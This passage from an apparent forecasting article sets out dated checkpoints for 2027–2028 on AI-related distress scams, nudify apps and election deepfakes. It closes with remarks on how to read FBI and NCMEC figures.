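| April 2027 | The FBI's annual report for 2026 | Losses to AI-related distress scams stay below $10 million, or rise while the average loss falls | Losses more than double, with human crews still making the calls and taking large sums |
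| Spring 2027 | FTC reports of criminals posing as family or friends in 2026 | Between 25,000 and 45,000, unless criminals have automated whole calls | More than 70,000, with no sign of automation |
| Early 2028 | Surveys of teenagers in EU countries and similar countries without a ban on nudify apps | Fewer new makers where the apps became harder to reach | No difference, even though access clearly fell |
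| Late 2028 | Visits to nudify sites that have cut their prices sharply | Little change unless publicity or access also changed | A rise of more than a quarter from price alone |
| November 2028 | The American presidential election | No deepfake changes the result in a way researchers can demonstrate | A comparison of similar voters finds that one did |

The FBI's total of AI-related complaints is a poor test of a forecast. The category will be only in its second year, and more victims and officials will know to mention AI, so the total could rise well above the first year's 22,364 even if crime does not increase. The average loss would be more informative, as would the number of distress scams of every kind, if the FBI publishes it.

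NCMEC's 2026 figures should be easier to interpret than earlier ones, because 2025 and 2026 are the first two full calendar years under the REPORT Act. If reports of financial sextortion rise far above 50,000, the new law will be a much weaker explanation than it was for 2024.
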